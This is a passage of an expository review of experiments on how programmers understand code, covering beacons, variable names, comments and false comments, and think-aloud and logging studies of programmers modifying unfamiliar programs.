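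Leppan (2008), in *The Impact of an In-Depth Code Comprehension Tool*, tested whether teaching students to look for beacons improves their understanding of code. Some students in an introductory course used BeReT, a program that encourages students to identify beacons in short algorithms, while others relied on ordinary lecture materials. He also recorded eye movements while students answered questions such as which line of a selection sort swaps two elements. His results indicate that the tool can significantly improve comprehension.

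This makes it more plausible that recognizing beacons is useful, and not just something experts happen to do. But Leppan's comparison does not isolate the effect of beacons, because BeReT also lets students group related lines and study programming plans, and it gave them a different kind of practice from the lectures. In addition, a question about which line performs a swap tests the same skill the tool trains, and a student could answer it correctly without being able to tell a working sort from a broken one.

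### Small programs and inexperienced readers

Most of these experiments used a few lines of textbook code. A swap is hard to miss in a short sorting routine because it makes up much of the text. In a large program, a reader has to find the swap first, and may see several others that have nothing to do with sorting. Brooks's theory explains how readers could find the relevant one, since a hypothesis about the program tells them roughly what to search for, but a program that fits on one page hardly tests that search.

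Sorting and averaging are also among the first things that programming courses teach. An expert has seen them many times, so she may remember a sort well because she knows that algorithm, more than because she has a general skill at recognizing beacons. Much commercial code has no textbook version. For example, a firm's rules for when to reorder stock may have no typical fragment like the swap in a sort, so people reading that code probably rely more on names and comments.

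In the fill-in-the-blank studies, the experimenters also deliberately withheld the program's purpose. That was sensible, since a description such as "computes the average, ignoring 99999" would have given away part of the answer. But programmers normally know a program's purpose before they start reading. With that description, some of the 41 students might have checked the count and found the error, or they might have become even more confident in the usual line. The experiment cannot show which would have happened.

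The student samples make the results harder to extend to professionals. The "advanced" programmers who completed the averaging program had as little as two semesters of training. If reliance on familiar patterns grows with experience, the unconventional version might mislead professionals even more often. But they may equally have seen enough odd code to be suspicious of the conspicuously unusual `Sum := -99999`. At work, a professional could also check a doubtful answer by running the program on two numbers.

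## Experiments on variable and function names

Renaming variables doesn't change what a program does, so an experimenter can give two similar groups of programmers the same code with different names. If one group understands it better, the names are probably the reason.

### Original names compared with single letters

Avidan and Feitelson (*Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, 2017) tested nine professional developers with 3 to 20 years' experience at a large Israeli technology company. They used six functions from popular Java libraries, all of which work on text or arrays (numbered lists of values), so the developers needed no specialist knowledge. The researchers replaced each function's name with `xxx`, so that only the variable names could help or mislead, and asked the developers to explain what the function did. The developers thought aloud and could use pen and paper, but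 could not run the code.

For each function, one group of developers saw the original variable names throughout, and a second group started with `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. Once a developer in the second group had given an answer, or after ten minutes, the experimenter revealed the names of either the parameters or the local variables (those that exist only inside the function), and later revealed the rest. The recorded time ended at the first correct answer. Some developers in the second group therefore had help from real names before they answered correctly, and they would probably have needed longer with letters alone.

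| Function | What it does | Original names | Letters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of an array | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds where any of several strings first occurs in a text | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | Extracts every piece of text between two markers | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat` | Repeats a text a given number of times | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
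| `replaceChars` | Exchanges single characters for others | 4.5–10 minutes, 2 of 4 wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens a text by replacing its middle | 1 wrong, 1 gave up after 21 minutes | Similar times, all correct |

The original names gave a statistically significant advantage in the first three functions. In `reverse`, all six letters-first developers found the correct answer only after they saw the parameter names. A `- 1` in the code suggests that the function stops just before the end position, but none of them realized this until the experimenter revealed the name `endIndexExclusive`. A good name can therefore help readers notice a detail in the code, as well as save them from having to look at it.

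Names saved readers work in `repeat`, which calls `arraycopy`, a library function that many programmers find hard to follow. Every developer who first saw `repeat` with letters in place of names read the documentation for `arraycopy`. Those who saw the original names did not, and seemed to give the call little attention, but they still understood `repeat` correctly. The difference in time was not significant, but after discarding an interrupted session, Avidan and Feitelson had only three developers in each group, too few to detect anything except a very large effect.

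Shape of Code's *Experimental method for measuring benefits of identifier naming*, an independent analysis of the same data, estimates an average delay for letters-first developers of 268 seconds if they saw the parameter names next and 342 seconds if they saw the local variable names next. This agrees with the developers' own ratings, which favored parameters as more helpful in 79% of cases. But the analysis estimates a single average delay across all the functions, so it doesn't show the two where the original names seem to have done harm.

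### How readers misunderstood `replaceChars`

The code of `replaceChars` appears in Avidan's thesis, Avidan (2016), in *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*. This is a shortened version:

```java
String xxx(String str, String searchChars, String replaceChars) {
    StringBuilder buf = new StringBuilder();
    for (int i = 0; i < str.length(); i++) {
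        char ch = str.charAt(i);
        int index = searchChars.indexOf(ch);
        if (index < 0) {
            buf.append(ch);
        } else if (index < replaceChars.length()) {
            buf.append(replaceChars.charAt(index));
        }
    }
    return buf.toString();
}
```

The function goes through `str` one character at a time. It replaces each character that occurs in `searchChars` with the character at the same position in `replaceChars`, and copies the others unchanged. For example, if `str` is `hello`, `searchChars` is `el` and `replaceChars` is `ip`, every `e` becomes `i` and every `l` becomes `p`, which gives `hippo`.

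Three of the four developers who saw the original names said within a few minutes that the parameters made the function's purpose fairly clear. They took it for an ordinary search and replace, which would look for `el` as a unit and return `hiplo`, and said they only needed to verify this. One of them examined the code further and changed his answer, but the other two kept the wrong answer.

The parameter names are accurate, since `searchChars` holds the characters to search for. But its type is `String`, Java's type for text, and a programmer who sees a search string next to a replacement string will naturally think of search and replace. Avidan and Feitelson add that non-native English speakers may treat "chars" and "string" as synonyms. Some of the developers suggested using an array of characters instead, which would have removed the conflict between the name and the type.

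Avidan also ran a small online survey that showed developers only function headers, this time with the functions' real names. Eight of the nine who answered the question about `replaceChars` described it as replacing one piece of text with another. The misunderstanding therefore extended beyond two people, and the function's real name did not prevent it. Because respondents had no code to check, the survey is evidence about what the header suggests, but not about whether people verify it.

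The names in `abbreviateMiddle` were worse. One variable, `targetSting` (a misspelling in the original), sounds like a piece of text but holds the number of characters to keep from the original text. Another is called only `length`, and developers asked what it was the length of. But they also wondered why anybody would write such a function, so its odd purpose may explain some of their difficulty.

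### Whether misleading names are worse than meaningless ones

Avidan and Feitelson conclude that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, but the conclusion is plausible, because a reader who sees `a` knows that she has learned nothing from it.

The numbers are very small. Eight developers worked on `replaceChars`, four in each group, and two gave wrong final answers. If those two would have been wrong whichever names they saw, chance alone would still have put both in the original-names group about 21% of the time. Adding `abbreviateMiddle` gives four failures in eight attempts with the original names and none in eight with letters first. That seems more convincing, but the same eight developers worked on both functions, and Avidan and Feitelson recognized how bad the names were only after the experiment had begun.

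The design also gave letters-first developers more chances to answer correctly. They could correct a wrong answer when the experimenter revealed more names, and it still counted as correct, while developers who saw everything at once had no such prompts to reconsider. In `replaceChars`, letters-first developers understood the function by the time they had seen one set of real names, whichever set it was. Some of them apparently gave the right answer while looking at the misleading parameters. The order of reading may therefore have mattered more than the names, because these developers had worked through the code before they saw any name that suggested search and replace.

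A few clear cases are enough to show that ordinary names in respected libraries can lead professionals to wrong conclusions, and the experiment provides them. It also suggests that such errors can persist even when developers try to check their interpretation, since those who misread `replaceChars` had said they would verify their idea. It does not show how common such names are, because Avidan and Feitelson chose the six functions by hand.

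A deliberately false name can create its own problem in an experiment, although it would seem to make a clearer test. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, discusses an example from Soloway and Ehrlich's 1984 experiments, in which programmers had to fill in a missing `<` or `>`. One program calculated the smallest of several numbers but stored it in a variable called `max`. The only sign that it calculated the minimum was that `max` started at a very large number.

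A programmer who trusted the name would choose the comparison that finds a maximum, and the experimenters would count that as wrong. But she could reasonably have decided that the name was right and the starting value was the bug. Feitelson objects that a prominent name in the program flatly contradicted an inconspicuous number. `replaceChars` doesn't raise this doubt, because its code is complete and anyone can run it to see what it does.

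### How much descriptive names help

Larger experiments have measured the benefit of good names more precisely. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find one defect in each of six short functions. Each developer saw names made of whole words, abbreviations and single letters, so the study could compare the same person's results with each kind of name. Three functions had *semantic defects*, where the code runs but computes the wrong thing, and three had *syntax errors*, such as a missing semicolon, which stop the program from running.

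One function was supposed to join two lists of equal length. It contained these lines inside a loop:

```csharp
result[index] = first;
result[index + 1] = second;
```

The second line should use `index + length`, so that the second list comes after the first. As written, joining `[1, 2]` and `[3, 4]` gives `[1, 2, 4, 0]`, because the loop overwrites the 3 and never fills the last place. In the version with letters, the faulty line is `e[f + 1] = h`.

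With whole words, the developers found 0.78 semantic defects a minute, 19% more than the roughly 0.65 they found with abbreviations and letters. The effect size, *d_z*, was 0.32, so the average gain was about a third of the standard deviation of the gains across developers. If those gains followed a bell curve, about 63% of developers would be faster with words. The difference between abbreviations and letters was not significant, and neither was the effect of names on finding syntax errors.

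A reader can find a missing semicolon without understanding the names or knowing what the function is for. To see that `index + 1` is wrong, she has to know what the function should do and compare the code with that. Hofmeister and colleagues give the example of a login function that mistakenly tests `password == user`. Here too, the names make the bug fairly obvious because they conflict with the code. With letters instead of words, the same test is `p == u1`, which looks like any other comparison.

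The experiment may understate the value of words as names, because a comment above each function described its purpose and explained every variable, even in the versions with letters. Developers reading letters or abbreviations could look up the meanings there, and they spent longer on these comments than developers reading words. Without the comments, they might have failed entirely on some functions.

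The abbreviations may have been unusually poor. Hofmeister and colleagues made most of them mechanically, by removing vowels and keeping up to three consonants. Feitelson points out that this turned `start` into `str`, which programmers normally read as "string", although the variable held an array of numbers. The result for abbreviations therefore partly reflects misleading names, and programmers might have done better with more natural ones such as `res` for `result`.

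Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, tested whether more detail helps when names are already words. They gave 88 students and professional developers short Java classes in which the names were either mostly single words, such as `capitalize`, or compounds, such as `capitalizeFirstLetter`. Participants found semantic defects about 14% (29.5 seconds) faster with the compounds. The effect was small (*d_z* = 0.27) and only just significant (*p* = 0.048). As in the C# experiment, names had no significant effect on finding syntax errors.

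With compound names, participants also scrolled back and forth less and spent more of their time on the lines before the defect. Schankin and colleagues suggest that these names were easier to remember, so participants had less need to go back.

Compound names mainly helped the more experienced half of the sample, who had been programming for at least seven years. They averaged 160 seconds with compound names and 208 with single words (*d_z* = 0.52). The less experienced half averaged 226 and 238 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the theory that experts gain more from familiar cues because they have more knowledge for a name to bring to mind. But Schankin and colleagues tested each half separately and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the effect differs between the two halves.

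One of their programs also contained a hint about its bug. It should have capitalized the first letter of each word, but it called the function that makes the letter lowercase. As Feitelson notes, a program that only has to capitalize letters doesn't need a lowercase function, and the faulty version never calls the capitalizing one. A participant who noticed the unused function could find the bug with little help from the names.

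Both experiments measured speed among people who succeeded. Hofmeister and colleagues removed 63 of the 135 developers who finished, some for weak C# skills or distractions and 15 for needing more than three attempts at a defect. This reduces noise, but it may also have removed people who struggled because of uninformative names. The participants also knew that every program contained a defect, which readers of real code usually do not know. None of the whole-word names were deliberately false, so the experiments tested the benefit of informative names, not the harm of misleading ones.

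### Results that limit the claim

Some experiments have found no clear benefit from good names. A well-known 2006 experiment by Lawrie and colleagues compared full names, abbreviations and single letters. The difference was significant in only 3 of 12 functions, according to *Meaningful Identifier Names* by Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, 113 people read versions of six mathematical functions, some with long expressions and some with the expressions broken up by well-named or badly named variables. Results differed significantly between the two most different versions in only one function.

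Beniamini and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 56 students had to repair a function that completes a list of web addresses. Of the 17 students who saw full names, 11 succeeded, compared with 18 of the 21 who saw single letters for the parameters and the most important list. The odds of success were about three times higher with the letters, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 15.8, so the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds to a nearly sixteenfold increase. Beniamini and colleagues describe this as a failure to find a difference, rather than evidence that there is none.

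In a second task, students had to work out the purpose of a C function that counts the bits set to 1 in a block of data. Seven of the 26 students given full variable names succeeded, as did 8 of the 28 given letters instead. Most of the students struggled with this kind of low-level operation, and a good variable name is little help to a reader who does not understand the operators around it.

When the same students compared two versions of a function, between 71% and 82% chose the one with longer names. As with the ratings of function headers in the beacon experiments, this preference does not prove that the names help.

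A single letter can also be informative. Beniamini and colleagues found that single letters made up between 9% and 20% of variable names in popular projects written in C, Java and Perl. In an online survey, many programmers associated `i`, `j` and `k` with positions in a loop, `s` with a string and `t` with time. Because `i` is conventional, readers lose little or nothing when a short loop uses it instead of `currentPosition`. But these conventions can also mislead readers, who may take `s` for text when it holds a number of seconds. Programmers associated `f` with a decimal number about as often as with a function.

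The letters in the naming experiments may therefore also have carried some meaning. In `indexOfAny`, two developers who saw the version with letters first thought the code went through a text character by character, but it went through several separate texts. Avidan and Feitelson suspect that the letter `b` made them think of a single object, which the original plural name, `searchStrs`, would have corrected.

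Two names may also be clear separately but easy to confuse with each other. Al Madi and Zang tested this in 2022 with 43 participants in two experiments, reported in *Would a Rose by any Other Name Smell as Sweet?*. They compared more distinct pairs of names with pairs that look alike (`i` and `j`), sound alike (`write` and `right`) or mean nearly the same thing (`count` and `number`). In their pilot, 33% of participants repaired a noughts-and-crosses program that used `i` and `j`, compared with 66% when the names were `row` and `column`. But the pilot had only 12 participants, and the difference was not significant. The main experiment also found no significant effect on debugging.

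These results don't establish that similar names are harmless. Some difference appeared among advanced programmers, but only nine of the 31 people in the main experiment were in that group. Even if people had clearly done worse with `i` and `j` than with `row` and `column`, that wouldn't have shown that similarity was the cause, because `row` and `column` also describe the board as well as being easier to tell apart.

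### How honest programmers choose misleading names

Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, ran experiments on naming with 334 students and professional developers. In the main survey, participants read descriptions of programming situations and suggested names for the variables and functions they would need. They also interpreted names that Feitelson and colleagues had chosen.

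Feitelson and colleagues estimated how likely two people were to choose the same name. If *p_i* is the share of people who chose name *i*, the chance that two people both chose it is *p_i*², and adding this up over all the names gives

*P* = Σ *p_i*².

Median agreement across 47 sets of answers was only 6.9%. It reached 65% for a data structure representing a maze, which 28 of 35 people gave the same name, but was about 3% for one version of a question about overtime pay, where 43 people suggested 37 different names. The formula tends to overstate agreement in small samples. If 40 people gave 40 different names, it would produce 2.5% rather than 0%.

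People usually understood a name they would not have chosen. Nearly everyone agreed, for example, that `arrangeFilesByName(files)` sorts files. They disagreed about details that the name left out. When asked what `pay(hours, rate)` does, 49 people thought it calculates how much to pay and 36 thought it transfers the money, so a programmer who calls it to display an estimate could make a payment by mistake.

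Feitelson and colleagues divide naming into three steps: choosing which ideas to include, choosing a word for each idea, and putting the words together. People may take these steps without noticing, and any of them can make a name misleading. To name a limit of four benefit points a month, many people wrote something like `max_benefits`, while others added `per_month`. The shorter name is accurate, but a reader could take it for a limit on the total. The programmer who chose it already knew that the limit was monthly, which made the omission hard for her to notice.

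The words in a name can mislead readers even when the name expresses the right ideas. Feitelson and colleagues deliberately included the ambiguous call `add([1,2,3], [4,5,6])`. About 71% of people expected it to add the numbers in pairs and return `[5,7,9]`, while 21% expected the joined list `[1,2,3,4,5,6]`. Only four people mentioned both possibilities. The rest may have considered the alternative without writing it down, but probably most of them did not think of it.

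Programmers also take words from the description of a task. When an English description referred to "benefits", almost everyone used that word in the name. With a Hebrew description, people chose various words, including "treat", "gift" and "bonus". The code did not exist yet, so they could base the names only on what it was meant to do. A name chosen this way is wrong from the start if the finished code does something else.

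Readers can also overlook evidence against their interpretation. The Java method `nullToEmpty(char[] array)` replaces a missing array with an empty one, but in Avidan's survey, five of seven developers thought it replaces missing entries in an array. The type `char[]` rules out their reading, because an array of that type cannot have missing entries.

When Feitelson and colleagues taught people the three steps, two independent judges preferred the resulting names to the earlier ones by about two to one. The new names tended to be longer and include more ideas. However, the judges did not measure whether other programmers made fewer mistakes with them.

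### When readers wrongly think they understand

A reader who knows she doesn't understand a function can run it or ask somebody, but one who is wrong and confident has no reason to do either. Feitelson mentions a measure by Scalabrino and colleagues of how deceptive code is, based on the gap between how well people think they understand it and how well they actually do.

Suppose ten people read a function with misleading names. Eight say they understand it, but only three of them can answer questions about it correctly. Ten others read the same function with letters for names. Two say they understand it, and both answer correctly. Five people in the first group now hold a false belief about the function, and nobody in the second group does. An experimenter who counted only correct answers would miss this and rate the misleading names slightly better, by three to two.

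Avidan and Feitelson did not calculate such a measure, but they recorded comments that illustrate both kinds of gap. The developers who misread `replaceChars` had said early on that its purpose was quite clear. For `repeat`, letters-first developers who had the right answer offered it as a guess and put their confidence at 60% or 80%. These remarks come from a few people and concern different functions, so they cannot establish how names affect confidence in general, but they suggest that future experiments should ask people how sure they are as well as what they think the code does. An experiment that records only the answers counts a cautious wrong guess, which the reader would probably have tested before relying on it, the same as a mistake she would have acted on.

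## Experiments on comments

Experimenters can test comments much as they test names, by giving similar groups of people the same code with different comments or none. Nearly all these experiments test whether accurate comments help. Very few measure the effect of false ones, which matters more to someone who has to approve another programmer's code.

The first results on accurate comments were discouraging. Shneiderman's *Experimental testing in programming languages, stylistic considerations and design techniques* summarized what researchers knew by 1975. P. R. Newsted had found that comments and descriptive names might make Fortran programs of fewer than 30 lines harder to understand. L. Weissman had run several experiments on comments, names and layout, but none led to clear advice.

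### Comments combined with procedures and names

In 1988, Tenny gave 148 students versions of a program written in the language PL/I. The versions differed in whether they had comments and in how Tenny had divided the program into procedures, which are named pieces of code that the rest of a program can call. According to Nielebock, Krolikowski and colleagues, in *Commenting Source Code*, students answered more questions correctly when they had comments, however the program was divided, but the difference was significant only when the program was a single block.

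One possible reason is that dividing a program creates names. If a programmer moves ten lines into a procedure called `sort_orders`, a comment above them reading "sort the orders" becomes redundant. However, a 1981 experiment by Woodfield and colleagues, with 48 students and a Fortran program, had the opposite result. Comments helped significantly when the program was divided into modules but not when it was one block. Neither experiment proves that the benefit of comments depends on how a program is divided, because a benefit of the same size can be statistically significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in another.

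Takang, Grubb and Macredie (1996) gave 89 computer science students code in Modula-2, a successor to Pascal, with or without comments and with full or abbreviated names. The students answered questions about the code and rated it. *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension* (Börstler and Paech, 2016) reports that comments significantly improved comprehension with both kinds of name, while full names made no significant difference. The students rated full names as significantly more meaningful than abbreviations, however, and Nielebock and colleagues note that the ratings did not support the benefit of comments.

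Takang and colleagues found that students' opinions showed a benefit from full names but not from comments, while their test scores showed the reverse. A student can see that `customerBalance` is more meaningful than `cstBal`, even if it doesn't help her answer a question about the program. To judge how much a comment helped, she would have to know how well she would have done without it. Takang and colleagues suspected that names made no difference to the test scores because the programs were too familiar and the students had too much time.

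Researchers still rely on such opinions. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed 54 studies of how the way code is written affects its readers. Nine of those studies used opinions as their only measure. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, cite evidence that readable code is not necessarily easy to understand. Opinions are worth collecting because they may help predict when a reader will stop checking, but they are poor evidence that the reader is right about what the code does.

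### Later trials with little benefit

Nielebock and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, an online experiment with 277 participants, 227 of whom they classed as professionals. The nine tasks each involved using, repairing or extending 7 to 27 lines of Java. Participants saw some tasks without comments, some with comments on individual statements (*implementation comments*), and some with a description of the whole class or method (*documentation comments*). The code had names such as `foo` and `string1`, which should have made the comments especially useful.

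The comments had almost no effect. Whether people solved a task depended mainly on which task it was, and among professionals who solved it, the type of comment made no significant difference to their time. Shape of Code's *performance impact of comments on tasks taking a few minutes* (2021), a reanalysis of the same data, estimates that documentation comments slowed people down by about 30 seconds, when the average time was 205 seconds. This is plausible because the functions were so short, and reading a description of ten lines can take nearly as long as reading the lines. A single estimate across all the tasks can also detect a delay too small to show in separate tests of each task.

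In one task, professionals did significantly worse with implementation comments. Without comments, 63 of 66 (95%) solved it, compared with 56 of 72 (78%) with them. The comments explained the concepts of a prefix and a suffix. Nielebock and colleagues suggest that readers mistook the two text variables, which were the input and the output, for the prefix and the suffix. If so, an accurate comment misled people much as the accurate name `searchChars` did. But the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and with nine separate tests on professionals, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 7% of the time.

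When asked afterwards, professionals were more favorable to comments than their results justified. In 132 answers they said that comments saved time, and in 37 that comments took extra time. They may have been thinking of their ordinary work, where functions are longer and their names have not been replaced with `foo`. The experiment is weak evidence about such work, because participants could understand most of the tasks by reading the code and could use their own programming tools.

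Börstler and Paech tested 104 students on five Java methods of 22 to 54 lines, each in three versions. One version had "good" comments inside the method, which added information to the code, such as "Add all available analysis data (sublines)." Another had "bad" comments, which only repeated the code, such as "Add sublines." The third had no comments. Students' readability ratings differed significantly among the versions, but their ability to fill in missing parts of the code from memory did not.

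Every version, including the one with no other comments, kept a comment above the method that described its general purpose. In Brooks's terms, all the students could start with the same primary hypothesis. The experiment therefore tested whether extra comments help someone who already knows what a method is for. A reader who didn't know might have gained more from them. The result may also be unreliable. FORRT's *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to repeat published studies, describes a 2024 replication that did find a significant difference in comprehension among the types of comment.

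An average effect near zero can also mean that some comments help and others hinder. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect Of Comments On Program Comprehension*, gave 20 students 12 pieces of Java code, with and without comments. The effect of comments on performance ranged from a 30% decrease to a 34% increase, depending on the piece of code. With only 20 students, some of this spread is probably due to chance. But there is no reason to expect a comment that restates an obvious line to help as much as one that explains a difficult line.

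Students seem to gain more from comments than professionals do, though the comparison is weak. Nielebock and colleagues list a 2003 experiment by Nurvitadhi and colleagues in which 103 students scored significantly better when a Java program had comments on both its classes and its methods. In a 1978 experiment they also list, comments made no difference to 36 professionals modifying Fortran code. The students were mostly answering questions about a program, whereas the professionals had to change or use code, so the type of task may explain the difference as well as experience does. The 50 novices in Nielebock and colleagues' own experiment also did not clearly benefit from comments.

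### Experiments with false comments

Nielebock and colleagues describe ten earlier experiments, none of which tested comments that contradict the code. Börstler and Paech's "bad" comments come closest, but they were redundant rather than false. For their own experiment, Nielebock and colleagues deliberately wrote comments that agreed with the code.

Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of commenting validity, placement, and style*, examined comment validity as one of three possible influences on how trustworthy people find code. Trust is relevant because a reviewer who distrusts a function is more likely to check it, but a trust rating doesn't measure whether she has a false belief about what the function does.

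Experiments in which people debug, review or predict the output of code with a deliberately false comment seem to be very rare, and there is no established figure for what share of readers such a comment misleads or how much it slows them down. This gap is serious because programmers often change code without updating its comments, and reviewers need to catch the false ones. *What really happens when a dev vibes with the code?* did test AI models this way, giving them the same code with different styles of comment, one of which was confident and wrong.

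Trials of accurate comments can't show whether false ones mislead people. If an accurate comment doesn't change how well people score on understanding a function, they may have ignored it, in which case a false comment would do no harm. But they may instead have believed it and found the code easy enough to understand anyway, in which case a false comment might still mislead them.

A direct experiment could show `f`, the version of `remove_duplicates` with meaningless names, to three groups. One group would see no docstring, another the accurate docstring "Return a copy of the list", and the third the false docstring "Return the list with duplicates removed". Everyone would say what `f([3, 3, 5])` returns. The false docstring would account only for errors beyond those made by the group with no docstring.

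Asking people for a function's output also prompts them to trace the code, which they might not do in an ordinary review. The experimenter would therefore need other groups who only decided whether to approve the function, without knowing anything was wrong with it. If people shown the false docstring approved it more often than people shown none, that would be much better evidence about how people review code than a mistake on a test question.

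### What a comment can claim

A name is usually a few words long, whereas a programmer can use a comment to state a condition, guarantee something about the rest of the program, or explain why the code is the way it is. Tan (2009) gives an example from Linux, where the comment "Caller must hold instance lock!" appears above a function named `reset_hardware`. A lock makes one part of a program wait while another operates the device. Another function calls `reset_hardware` without taking the lock, which is a bug. A reader can recognize the bug from the comment, since the name doesn't indicate that a lock is necessary.

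A false comment can use the same kind of claim to hide a bug. Here is an invented example:

```python
def average(values):
    # Callers never pass an empty list.
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

If `values` is empty, its length is zero, and dividing by zero makes Python stop with an error. A careful reader who saw this function without the comment would probably wonder about empty lists. With the comment, she has an answer before she has looked for one. To check it, she would have to examine every part of the program that calls `average`, because tracing these lines would not tell her whether it is true. So a false comment can mislead even someone who has understood all the code in front of her.

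Renaming the parameter `nonempty_values` would imply much the same thing, so names and comments differ in degree. But a name rarely has room to specify who guarantees that the list isn't empty, or why. Comments that give reasons are particularly persuasive. If a comment reads "No check needed here, because the payment form rejects negative amounts", a reviewer may accept a missing check that she would otherwise have questioned. But the form may have changed since the comment was written, or another part of the program may supply amounts that never went through it.

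The computer ignores both comments and the wording of names, but programmers have to repeat a function's name wherever they use it, so they have more chances to notice that it is wrong. Someone who calls `count_orders` and gets back a list of customers will soon see the mistake. An ordinary comment inside a function appears in only one place, and a programmer can change the line below it without editing the comment. Tests of the program's behavior won't show that the comment is out of date.

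### Readers can skip comments

Programmers can ignore a comment, but they can't easily read `if item not in seen` without taking in the name `seen`. Of the 86 people who left remarks in Nielebock and colleagues' experiment, 12 professionals said they mistrusted comments, and six professionals and one novice said they had ignored them. One participant wrote: "Don't trust the comment ... only the debugger tells the truth!" A 2014 experiment by Salviulo and Scanniello, with 18 students and 12 professionals, also suggested that professionals tend to ignore comments while students consider them important. If these people behave at work as they described, a false comment would often do them less harm than a false name.

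But this protection against false comments may be weakest when the code is hard to follow. The students in Abdelsalam and colleagues' experiment mostly looked at the code before the comments, and how much of the comments they read depended on how well they understood the code. A reader with this habit would skip a false comment on a simple loop, where she could easily have found the error. She would turn to the comments when she couldn't follow the code, and would then be less able to tell if one was false.

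## Observing programmers as they read: spoken thoughts, eye movements and brain activity

Test answers don't show what a reader left unchecked, so researchers have also filmed programmers thinking aloud, logged which parts of a program they opened, tracked their eye movements and measured blood oxygen in their brains.

### A guess that ended up in the program

In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986), Letovsky and Soloway describe filming six professional programmers as they added a feature to an unfamiliar program. Four had 3 to 20 years' experience, and two had less than 3. The program was about 300 lines of Fortran that managed a small database of names, addresses and phone numbers. The new feature had to let users restore a record they had deleted in the same session. Three of the six programmers finished within the 90-minute limit.

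One programmer wrote his restoring routine by adapting the existing `DELETE` routine, where he came across a line he did not understand:

```fortran
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

He looked up `NCHNGE` in the documentation and learned that it held the number of database changes made during the current session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line into his own routine.

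The reason for counting changes was in the main routine, which he wasn't looking at:

```fortran
IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB(...)
```

At the end of a session, the program saves the database only if `NCHNGE` is not zero. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so the new routine should have subtracted one from `NCHNGE`. If a user deletes a record and then restores it, the count should go from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and the program should save nothing. In his version the count reaches 2, and the program saves an unchanged database.

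The documentation was accurate, but it described only what the variable held, not what the program used it for. The programmer guessed its purpose and said he was guessing, but he did not look for the other places where the program used `NCHNGE`.

Another line in `DELETE`, `IREC = 0`, visibly puzzled four of the six programmers on film. `IREC` normally held the position of the current record, or 0 if there was none. One programmer traced the value forward through the program until he found out what the line did. A more experienced one immediately explained it from the documentation: the record was gone, so its position should be 0. He missed the line's actual purpose, which was to prevent a later search from reusing the deleted record's position, so his version searched the database unnecessarily whenever a user deleted a record and restored it straight away.

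These two programmers had the same code and documentation, but only one of them checked. Letovsky and Soloway believe that programmers are most likely to accept an unverified assumption when it seems plausible, hard to check and unimportant. Both mistakes fit that description, since they wasted only a little computing time, but a few episodes are not enough to test the idea.

Another line, `IREC = OLDREC`, had no effect because the two variables were always equal by then, but none of the programmers who studied the program in detail noticed this. Brooks's theory implies that readers notice surplus code because no hypothesis accounts for it. This line looked like part of a scheme for reusing the result of the last search, so readers had a hypothesis that seemed to account for it. Surplus code can evidently be as easy to overlook as a missing line if it resembles part of a familiar plan.

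Thinking aloud may change how people read. The programmers had to say what they were looking at and why, and an interviewer prompted them when they fell silent. A programmer who has to give a reason may invent one, or may notice a weakness in her reasoning that she would otherwise have missed. In Pennington's second study, the shift towards understanding a program's purpose was stronger among programmers who thought aloud, which suggests that talking can affect what people learn. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the two programmers who did not react to `IREC = 0` may have understood it, misunderstood it or skipped it. The best evidence of the false beliefs is therefore the code that the programmers wrote, because its errors match their spoken guesses.

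### How much of a program readers open

Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987), in *Mental models and software maintenance*, analyzed videotapes of experienced programmers extending a personnel database. Some read *systematically*, following data through the whole program before changing it, while others read *as needed*, studying only the parts that seemed relevant to the change. The systematic readers made successful changes, but the as-needed readers did not, because they missed how distant parts of the program affected one another. Later writers usually cite a 1986 version of this study, whose first author is David Littman.

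The programmers chose their own strategies, so the systematic readers may have succeeded because they were already better programmers. Samples in such studies are also nearly always small because the recordings take a long time to analyze. A perfect split between two groups is weaker evidence when the groups are small.

Koenemann and Robertson reached a more favorable view of as-needed reading. For *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (1991), they asked 12 programmers with 4 to 15 years' experience to modify a 636-line Pascal program for formatting text. The program had no comments, but the programmers could request a separate description of each routine and charts of how the routines fitted together. They had to ask for each item by name and received one at a time, so the record of what each programmer had in front of her was complete and did not depend on what she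 chose to say.

None of the programmers read the program systematically. On average, they opened a fifth of the routines, which contained less than a third of the code. One opened about a tenth of the code, and none opened much more than half. They never saw any mention of 24% of the routines, so they cannot have judged those routines irrelevant.

About a quarter of the routines were not opened by any of the 12 programmers. Most of these did simple jobs and had names such as `max`, `min` and `isdigit`, though a few were complex and important. If `max` had returned the smaller of two numbers, none of the programmers could have discovered it by reading. This is direct evidence that experienced programmers leave code unchecked, and stronger evidence than a recall score or a wrong answer. But the log does not show why they skipped a routine. They may have trusted the name `max`, or decided that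 the routine didn't matter for the change they were making.

The spoken remarks show that names guided the search. After seeing a routine called `putfoot`, which prints the footer of a page, one programmer correctly guessed that there was a matching `puthead` that worked the same way. He explained that "you like to believe other programmers are rational". The programmers worked through the execution of a piece of code in detail only twice in the whole experiment.

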